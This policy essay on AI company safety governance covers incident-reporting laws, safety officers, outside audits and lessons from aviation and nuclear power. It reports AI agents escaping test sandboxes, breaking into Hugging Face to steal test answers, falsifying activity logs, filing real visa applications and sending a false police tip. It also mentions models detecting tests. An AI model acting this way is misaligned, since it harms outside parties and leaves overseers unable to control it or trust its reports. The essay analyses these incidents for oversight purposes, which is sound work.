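*US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that cost at least $5,000 each to run, and estimated that it might need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers anything,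 so an investigator could not find the models from invoices.

The chairs compare US companies' use of Chinese open-weight AI with the earlier use of network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs' 12 recommendations include an "AI bill of materials" listing the models in a product, a standard on where models come from, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

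The duties in the AI Act depend on what a product does and how capable its model is, so a Chinese developer has the same duties as a French one. The House chairs care mainly about who made the model, because they argue that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary tests may not detect. A component's origin matters more when inspecting it reveals less, as was the case with AOG's engine parts.

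That reasoning is strongest for sensitive government work, where a hidden flaw could do great damage. It is weaker for a company that summarises customer calls on American servers. The committees accept that using American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending data to China. The bill of materials would be useful whatever one thinks of China, because a company that learned of a flaw in any model could quickly check whether it was using that model.

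None of these measures would stop a criminal from downloading the same model. The report describes attacks on several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The banks could have been targeted even if they had kept perfect records of their own software.

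## AI companies: safety officers, audits and incident reports

The EU AI Act's product rules mostly concern systems that companies sell, but some of the worst AI incidents of 2026 happened while developers were still testing their models. Preventing such incidents depends largely on the safety institutions at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. These companies now have safety officers, admit some outside evaluators and publish accounts of what went wrong, but they still set many of the terms of this oversight themselves.

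### Who can stop a release

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has the job closest to a traditional safety officer's. The officer oversees the company's main safety policy, which sets out the safeguards that models need as they become more capable. Under the 2025 version, the officer approved decisions to train or release models, received staff reports of possible violations and had to tell the board about serious ones. U.S. Steel's safety inspectors, by contrast, could only make recommendations. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, took the post in October 2024 while also serving as chief science officer. His seniority probably helps him get his decisions carried out, but he also judges the safety of models produced by research he helps lead.

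At OpenAI, a group of senior staff reviews the evidence on each new model and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. A board committee, chaired by the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, can overrule them and halt a release. OpenAI confirmed that power in 2025 in agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were reviewing its conversion to a more conventional company. Kolter does not work for OpenAI's management, so he has less to lose by blocking a release than an employee would, but the committee can act only on problems it hears about.

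Google DeepMind relies on internal councils of senior staff. Its published safety framework leaves major decisions to "appropriate" governance bodies and gives no single official the power to stop a release. There appears to be no public record of a safety officer or committee at any of the three companies blocking a model that the chief executive wanted to release, so outsiders don't know how well these powers work under commercial pressure.

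The EU's code of practice asks for a clearer separation of roles. The code is a voluntary document from July 2025, which companies can follow to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused. It divides responsibility for severe risks in four:

- A board committee oversees how the company manages them.
- Senior managers each answer for particular risks.
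- Another executive monitors the whole process and must not also run research or product development.
- Internal auditors or outside experts check that the process works.

A chief science officer could not fill the third role, though Anthropic may have given it to someone else. Under the code, companies should also promote a "healthy risk culture". The signs it lists include staff being able to challenge decisions, incentives that do not reward excessive risk, and staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns.

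### Resignations and whistleblowers

Some safety staff have raised their concerns by leaving. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That month Vox revealed that under OpenAI's exit agreements, employees could lose their shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped the clause and said it had never enforced it. In February 2026 the head of safeguards research at Anthropic left, and in September another Anthropic researcher quit publicly over the risks of AI, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for slower development.

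California now gives some of these employees legal protection. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025 (California Governor's Office, 2025). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), it protects people who tell regulators or their employer about violations of the law or dangers to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.

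The protection mainly covers employees whose job involves managing the most serious risks. An engineer elsewhere in the company who notices something alarming is less protected. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill late in its passage, according to a California State Assembly analysis. This is a serious gap because AI companies hire outside firms to build and run some of their safety tests. In the EU, the general whistleblower law has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026.

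### How the written frameworks scored

A safety framework is a company's published account of how it will find and control catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve of these documents against 65 weighted criteria. For each company and criterion, it gives a percentage, quotes the relevant passage and suggests improvements. The criteria come from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which draws on aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries.

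| Part of the framework (Stelling) | Median company | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere had the lowest, at 8%. The last column describes an imaginary company that copied the best-scoring commitment on every criterion. If one company scored 80% on governance and 20% on analysis, and another scored the reverse, each would average 50%, but the imaginary company would score 80%.

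The gap is widest in governance, which requires the least new science. Anthropic scored 75% on having an executive risk officer, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25%. The other eight companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

All twelve did badly at stating how much risk they would accept. Campos and colleagues suggest commitments such as keeping the chance that a model helps somebody damage critical infrastructure to no more than 10% per year. That figure is only an illustration and would be very high by aviation standards, but outsiders could at least argue about it, while they can do little with a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

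The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company can behave better or worse than its documents. OpenAI's zero for a risk officer, for instance, does not reflect a board committee that can halt a release. The scorers also belong to SaferAI, which proposed the scheme, and another group might have weighted the criteria differently. Even so, the documents' vague wording is a weakness, because regulators in California and the EU now use them to hold companies to account. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies say they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, so they could skip those steps without breaking a commitment.

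### What outside evaluators get to see

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors use confidential information to verify AI companies' safety claims. The auditors would study the company as a whole, including how it uses unreleased models, protects its secrets and makes safety decisions. They would also state the conditions under which their findings expire, since a software change can make last month's conclusion wrong.

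The proposal grades audits on four levels. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they get more access to confidential information and a broader view of the company. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do such an audit. The proposal also calls for a public-interest body to accredit auditors and remove bad ones, much as an American board has overseen company accountants since the Enron scandal.

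METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done some of the most detailed outside work so far. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody had given them. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do that much harm, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them trustworthy. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

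This is weak reassurance, because the models are quickly becoming more capable. The review was also fairly light, since it relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. In May, after seeing more confidential material, METR (2026) had concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from models that automate research. Anthropic allowed that criticism to be published, which is some evidence that it does not use its veto to suppress bad news.

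A few days before the October review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" to the company. The first results show the limits of this access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) based its conclusions partly on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help competitors. Readers had to trust METR's judgement, whereas the NTSB publishes its evidence. METR could, however, disclose the redactions and describe some of what was missing.

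Other companies have also given METR access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as running code or using websites, to reach a goal.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has too few staff, some of them have close friends at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some companies' employees, Gyges says, and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. METR itself disclosed the social ties, and its criticisms of Anthropic suggest that they have not made it timid. Anthropic's power to end the arrangement is a harder objection to answer, since Boeing could not simply dismiss the FAA.

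### A self-regulator on the Wall Street model

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. By September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one (Rubio-Licht 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that most American stockbroking firms must join. It writes rules, examines its members and can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it.

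That model depends largely on compulsory membership and government supervision. A firm that dislikes the broker authority's verdict cannot resign and keep trading with the public. An AI standards body without a law behind it would resemble the National Safety Council, which careful firms joined but others could ignore. OpenAI has also backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that would require leading developers to admit outside evaluators. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that such evaluators cannot change a company's behaviour unless somebody can make it fix the problems they find.

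### The Hugging Face incident

In June and July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of unreleased models. Agents running on these models got out of their closed test environment and onto the internet, as Cameron (2026) reported in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, and some falsified parts of their activity logs.

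According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed a security incident in mid-July, before OpenAI said on 21 July that its models had caused it. On 26 August OpenAI published a longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), alongside an independent report by METR and the research group Redwood Research.

That investigation covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the investigators agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. They could explain much of what the agents did, but not whether managers had ignored warnings. An inquiry into the GM ignition switch with similar limits would have covered the switch itself but not GM's committees. California's attorney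 general has opened his own investigation, which does not need OpenAI's consent.

OpenAI had not disclosed everything by then, either. Reuters later linked its agents to the hijacking of a German website in May.

### Why California did not require a report

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law defines four kinds of incident:

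- Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, leads to actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this kills or injures someone.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

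At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face incident "did not meet the threshold". The first three categories clearly do not fit, since the agents injured nobody and there is no sign of a billion dollars' damage. The fourth is closer, because some agents falsified records and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception. But the fourth also requires evidence that the episode materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and that condition is vague enough that a company or an official could say it was not met.

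Legislators had chosen a high threshold for reporting. Late amendments listed in the Assembly's analysis limited some categories to incidents that caused actual harm, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. An equivalent rule in aviation would not have covered the United crew who misread the Dulles chart and landed safely.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. That bill would also have required yearly outside audits.

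*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks that can improve later laws. That is a sensible aim when nobody knows which rules will work. But the public learned about the most informative incident in the law's first year from the victim and voluntary disclosures, and the incident did not trigger the state's own reporting channel.

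### What Anthropic disclosed

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and on 30 July disclosed three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. An outside firm had built the tests and told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some records, which contained a fourth case, from January. Staff found these records in August while gathering material that METR had requested, before METR had investigated anything. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records, had a model review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

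A government tester had a similar accident. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had acted outside the limits of its test in nine of 43 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), these actions affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was then its normal practice but no longer is.

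Anthropic disclosed more in October, as Hoefer (2026) describes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete applications between May and August, none of which the department processed. In July another model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October.

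A reporting deadline would not have helped the Philadelphia police much, because most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. California's deadline starts at discovery, so a company that rarely checks its records can comply with the law and still report an incident months after it happened. NHTSA's five-day rule for car defects has the same weakness.

### Rules in New York, Brussels and Washington

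New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after they determine that one has occurred. An earlier version of the bill was much tougher than California's law. According to the San Francisco Public Press, it covered incidents with only the potential for serious harm and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. The final maximum is $3 million. The act also creates a state office to monitor incidents. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that the act still gives some companies reason to avoid reporting. They also argue that reporting duties should extend to the companies that put models to use, because developers cannot see what happens when other people run downloadable models.

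In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The code of practice sets deadlines for a first report:

| Type of incident (EU code of practice) | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

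GovAI, an AI policy research group, reported in its brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face incident. On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. The companies may have a legal defence. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers tests on models that are not yet on sale. If they are right, the EU's rules would not cover the stage at which these incidents happened.

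The US federal government has no general AI law, but it published guidance in October 2026. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) comes from the national standards institute and two security agencies. It uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" for advanced AI and defines two kinds of event:

- A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.
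- A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The Hugging Face break-in and the visa applications both fit the first definition. If hackers trick an agent into stealing data, that is not primarily a control incident, because somebody instructed the agent to do it. Anthropic's misconfigured tests are probably an example of a near miss. When a model had an open internet connection by mistake but stayed within its task, no harm resulted, though the same error had led to a break-in elsewhere.

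The guidance sets out ten voluntary practices, including restricting agents' network access, rehearsing for incidents, preserving evidence and notifying the government. That month the White House's new AI task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process. This demand does not have the force of a statute, but companies that want government contracts may treat it as if it did.

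### Seven proposals and the fear of lawsuits

GovAI's brief argues that the existing rules neither bring incidents to light reliably nor spread the lessons. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Require developers to report near misses as well as incidents.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of the most serious cases.
4. Make it easier to trace an action to the agent responsible.
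5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Try out "safe harbours", which give legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

Even if California's rules had covered tests, the Hugging Face incident would not have fallen under them, because they would still have required actual harm or a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It probably would have if the rules had also required companies to report near misses. Mandatory independent investigations could have prevented OpenAI from setting limits on the investigators.

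The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* argues instead that voluntary channels generally suit near misses better, because broad legal duties would overwhelm officials with trivial reports and make companies more guarded with one another. The forum is an association of leading AI companies, whose members agreed in March 2025 to share some information about threats and weaknesses. The FAA's 390 automated alerts a month around Washington support the concern about trivial reports. But the airline pilots' voluntary reports there captured only a small part of the problem. A duty to report near misses could work if regulators at first defined near misses narrowly, for example as any test in which an agent had unintended access to the internet.

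Reporting incidents candidly is also legally risky. Hoefer notes that a good incident report records what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants to know. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, would therefore protect companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme.

Aviation offers two precedents for a safe harbour. NASA's scheme spares individual pilots a penalty for honest mistakes. The law on NTSB reports keeps the Board's conclusions out of damages suits but lets victims prove the facts in other ways. The NTSB law is a better model for companies. Hugging Face should still be able to recover its losses from OpenAI, and a safe harbour that cancelled the claim would leave the victim to bear those losses so that others could learn from the incident. A narrower safe harbour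 could keep the report itself out of court and reduce fines for companies that reported promptly. It should not cover a company that hid an incident until somebody else found it.

Who receives the reports also matters. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and treats the choice between a regulator and a non-regulatory agency as a basic design decision. The federal guidance directs reports to agencies that do not license AI models, so their role is closer to NASA's than to the FAA's. Companies may still worry that those agencies will pass the reports to prosecutors.

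The disclosures of 2026 show that companies will sometimes publish embarrassing facts without legal protection. But OpenAI did so after its victim had reported the attack, and Anthropic began its search after OpenAI's announcement. These cases are therefore weak evidence of what a company does when no one else knows about an incident.

### What is known about safety culture in these firms

There is very little good evidence about safety culture at frontier AI companies. None of the three appears to have published results from an anonymous staff survey like the one that revealed pressure on Boeing's delegates, although the EU code lists such surveys as a sign of a healthy risk culture. When the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, asked about incident response for its 2025 index, OpenAI replied that it "has developed and continues to improve" its programmes (*Indicator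 Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025), which almost any company could say.

Resignations reveal more but are hard to interpret. People who leave over safety know the company well, but they are its least satisfied staff, and those who think things are going well rarely say so publicly. The letter with 1,000 signatures shows that worry is widespread. It may also be a mildly good sign, since people who expected to lose their jobs for speaking up would probably not have signed. Mowshowitz (2026), an outside commentator, calls Anthropic's safety culture "relatively strong" but still inadequate in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, which is an informed opinion rather than a measurement.

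The best evidence is what companies did after a warning. Anthropic widened its search when METR's request turned up missing records, and it allowed METR to publish harsh reviews. OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May, and its agents attacked Hugging Face weeks later. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group that sponsored SB 53, told Mission Local that OpenAI had "continued business as usual" despite red flags. He may be right, but the investigators who could have tested his claim had agreed not to look into it.

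## The dispute over whether older safety institutions fit AI

After the incidents of 2026, people proposed many remedies from older industries, such as independent investigators, near-miss reports and protection for people who report candidly. Safety scientists tend to think these will work, because they see AI as one more complex system of people and machines. Sceptics reply that the older industries understood their machines much better than the AI industry understands its own.

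### The case that AI is not exceptional

Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, builds on the work of engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that safety is a property of a whole system, not of its parts. Suppose police use a model to predict crime and decide where to patrol. If officers already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, they make more arrests there, and engineers then retrain the model on those arrests. Making the model's output statistically fairer does not break this loop, because the arrest data still depends on where officers patrol.

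In Leveson's method, analysts start from the harm to avoid and work out what limits on the machine, the staff and the organisation would prevent it. Whoever controls a process needs a goal that includes those limits, a way to act on the process, feedback, and an accurate picture of the process. Dobbe finds all of this missing in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials who used a risk classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. A proper right of appeal would have supplied some of the feedback. But Dobbe adds that it would be naive to expect these methods to transfer easily, because AI systems are so flexible that it is hard to model what they might do.

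Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, are more confident. (AUC is a measure of a model's accuracy, and the title echoes Nader's.) They list six lessons from past disasters that they think the AI industry has not learned:

- Organisations underestimate risk. Developers of an American healthcare model used past spending to measure how ill patients were, so it underestimated the needs of Black patients, who spend less on care for the same conditions.
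- Incentives favour growth. Kroll and colleagues say that safety reviewers at AI companies lack a veto, though on paper Anthropic and OpenAI have given somebody one.
- Constant rush eats into safety margins. The US Navy cut safety work from an overhaul of the submarine Scorpion to get it back to sea, and later lost it.
- People suppress bad news. When a test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates could hurt the bank, its staff changed the assumptions in the risk model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later.
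- Safe components do not guarantee a safe system.
- Organisations push responsibility down to operators and users, who then take the blame, as the operator of Uber's test car did.

Some of the history behind the list is questionable. Kroll and colleagues say that Chernobyl investigators found no departure from procedure by the operators, but INSAG still found in its revised report that the operators had left too few control rods in the reactor.

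Like Silbey, they warn that a company cannot install a safety culture the way it installs an operating system. For example, appointing an official critic may achieve little, since experiments have found that a devil's advocate has limited effect when colleagues know the dissent is only a role. A critic needs information, protection and influence, and the company has to agree beforehand which objections will be decisive.

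Their best evidence that software companies can do this is site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running. Engineers set an "error budget", which is the amount of downtime a service is allowed. A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, the engineers can delay new features. Managers can overrule them, but the process deliberately makes this difficult.

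The error budget shows that a fast-moving company can commit to a limit in advance. However, outages are frequent, easy to count and bad for business, so the company soon learns whether its limit is sensible. It gets no such feedback about whether a model might help somebody build a weapon. Kroll and colleagues accept that when safety conflicts with a company's interests, pressure has to come from outside, for example from regulators.

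### What three disasters can prove

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are prone to the same normalisation of deviance as NASA before Challenger. They compare Challenger with the 737 MAX and with the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, when a valve stuck open and contradictory instruments misled the operators. They find four mechanisms:

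| Mechanism | In the older cases | In AI companies, according to Barkett |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's late schedule put the burden of proof on engineers who wanted to wait | Companies race one another, and the United States races China |
| False assurance from past success | Each shuttle flight that survived made the next approval easier | Each release without a catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to argue for |
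| Structural secrecy | Three Mile Island's operators handled faults informally, so others did not learn of them | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases |
| Erosion of independent oversight | The FAA trusted Boeing instead of checking | Companies write and enforce their own safety policies |

Barkett and colleagues chose these disasters because investigators had documented them exceptionally well. They say the cases show how the mechanisms work, but not how often they end in failure. Suppose 100 organisations do dangerous work, 90 of them are under production pressure, and three have a disaster. Even if pressure had nothing to do with the disasters, there would be a 73% chance that all three happened at organisations under pressure. To find out whether pressure matters, a researcher would have to study the other 97 as well.

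Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in every industry it covered, including aviation. They take this as support, but the inclusion of aviation also weakens any prediction of disaster, because flying became about 39 times safer over the past half-century. Evidently an industry can have these problems and still become very safe if other institutions limit them.

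They admit they have no direct proof of drift at AI companies. Resignations and rewritten safety policies could also come from companies that are learning. They propose distinguishing the two by checking whether companies revise their policies after new safety findings or after competitors' moves, but they have not yet done this. They also concede that a damaged rubber ring is easier to inspect than a flaw in a model, and that AI companies are much more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing was.

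Their recommendations are sensible even if AI companies are no worse than other organisations. Managers under pressure to ship should not be able to overrule the people who can halt a release. Companies should reply to safety objections in writing. They should also need evidence that a system is safe before each wider release, instead of going ahead unless somebody proves it is dangerous.

### Whether the practices suit research

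Some people who worry about catastrophic AI risk doubt that AI companies should copy high-reliability organisations. Pilots and surgeons do well-understood work, so experts can write a checklist and expect it to help, but AI researchers often do not know what a safe procedure would be. On this view, burdensome routines that do not fit the work will become symbolic and staff will get used to ignoring them, which is a way of normalising deviance. These sceptics still see value in a reporting culture and in the way airlines train junior crew members to challenge a captain's mistake.

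Kroll and colleagues share much of this worry and warn that documentation can become an empty ritual. The objection is a good one against detailed procedures and against certification to management-system standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. It is much weaker against independent investigators or a safety officer who can stop a release, because neither needs a complete rulebook.

Parts of AI research are also routine. A checklist could have caught the configuration error that left Anthropic's models online during their hacking tests.

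### General-purpose models that keep changing

Nuclear engineers can usually say in advance how a reactor might fail. Since a landmark American study in 1975, they have used fault trees, which break an accident down into smaller failures. Suppose a reactor loses cooling if both of its pumps fail or if their power supply fails. If each pump fails independently once in 100 times and the power once in 10,000, then:

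chance of losing cooling ≈ (0.01 × 0.01) + 0.0001 = 2 in 10,000

The answer is right only if the tree includes every important branch. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, argue that this condition fails for the most capable AI systems, which can do many tasks in open-ended settings. They describe an adapted method in which assessors work through a system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and what it could affect, then estimate risk in broad bands. This makes assessors less likely to miss a danger, but they cannot know that they have found every one.

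The objection is strongest against using a single certification to cover every use of a general-purpose model. Regulators can still certify a product with a defined purpose, such as a hiring tool or a neural network that detects runways. They can also investigate accidents and require suppliers to document their models.

Rapid change is a problem for any standard that takes years to write, and it also makes comparisons between models misleading. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that many AI companies judge a new model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, which may be their own previous model or a competitor's. If each of ten successive models adds 10% to the risk, the total becomes 2.6 times as high, even if no single release looked alarming. European transport regulation applies a stricter principle, that a new system may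 be no riskier than the best existing ones. AI companies could do something similar by keeping to a fixed baseline. Incident reporting works better than written standards when models change quickly, because reports describe the models people are using now.

### Misuse, misleading tests and no second chance

Unlike a mechanical fault in an aircraft, an attacker deliberately looks for the weakest part of a model's safeguards. A filter that stops 999 of 1,000 ordinary harmful requests may fail every time once somebody finds wording that gets past it. Failure rates measured in ordinary tests are therefore a less reliable guide to deliberate misuse. Publishing full investigation reports is also riskier, because they might teach others the method. Confidential audits and the power to delay a release remain useful. It also remains useful to ask in advance how people might misuse a model, which Ziosi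 and colleagues say most organisations do not do systematically.

A model may behave well in a test because it detects the test, as Volkswagen's diesels did, though a model might learn to do this without anyone intending it. This weakens performance standards and certification before release, since both rely on tests. AI companies can also monitor their models in real use, much as European authorities check cars already on sale. Whistleblowers and incident reports do not depend on the tests either.

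The most serious objection is that accident investigation may be no help after some AI disasters. Barkett and colleagues warn that a large AI failure might be impossible to recover from, or too obscure for investigators to explain. But this possibility makes near misses more valuable, because they may be the only warnings anyone gets. It also strengthens the case for the "premortem", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out how.

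Kroll and colleagues recommend premortems but reject the debate about existential risk, which they think distracts from how harm arises in real systems. They are right that speculation can draw attention away from present problems. However, agents that escape their test environments have become a present problem too, and engineers can investigate these escapes without agreeing on how bad the worst case would be.

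### Where numerical targets are possible

In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In all four, governments decide how much risk is acceptable and companies must show they stay within that limit. As of late 2024, AI companies largely decided both how much risk was acceptable and how to measure it.

| Field | Limit |
|---|---|
| American reactors | Core damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years |
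| French reactors | Core damage less than once in 100,000 reactor-years |
| British nuclear plants | A yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable |
| Medicines | Usually no single number; benefits must outweigh risks |

At the American limit, a fleet of 100 reactors would damage a core about once a century.

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. One framework that Stelling and colleagues graded sets its limit at a model that could guide a non-expert through making and using a weapon of mass destruction. A threshold like this is easier to test than a probability, but it leaves out how likely harm is and how much harm the company would accept.

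Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest using risk limits to help choose capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. An example shows why they do not trust risk estimates on their own. If 20 criminal groups a year attempt a major cyberattack, and a model's help raises each group's chance of success from 1% to 3%, the model adds 0.4 successful attacks a year on average. Safeguards that deny that help to 99% of the groups reduce the figure to 0.004, but safeguards that stop only 90% reduce it to 0.04, which is ten times as high. Nobody knows the number of groups or how well the safeguards work. A company that wants to release the model also has a reason to choose favourable numbers, a danger that the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) also raises.

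At a meeting described in the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing numerical limits. That is true, but nuclear engineers could test pumps and valves many times and put the results into a fault tree. No similar data exist on how attackers will use a new model.

Numerical targets are therefore realistic for events common enough to count, such as car crashes, a hiring tool's errors, or an agent exceeding its permissions. For rare catastrophes, the British nuclear approach is a better model. It relies less on numbers and requires operators to submit a safety case showing that any further reduction in risk would cost far more than it was worth.

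### The fear of repeating nuclear power

Opponents of strict licensing say that it stalled nuclear power and would do the same to AI. Delaying AI models would deprive people of whatever good those models would have done. But France, whose limit for core damage is ten times as strict as the American one, gets about two thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, compared with about a fifth in the United States. France built most of its reactors decades ago, so its example is weak evidence about the cost of licensing a new one today. It does suggest that an industry can operate on a large scale under a strict safety limit. Aviation has also grown enormously under compulsory certification.

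The fear that safety institutions would stall AI development is an argument only against requiring permission before developing or releasing a system. Near-miss reporting, independent investigation and whistleblower protection would delay very little work.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Many concern weapons and treaties, where AI and nuclear technology differ most. Private companies lead AI development, software is hard to monitor, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful for its concepts and warnings, even where nobody should copy the institution. The works on domestic safety rules, which draw on nuclear power and industries such as aviation, are more optimistic about direct borrowing.

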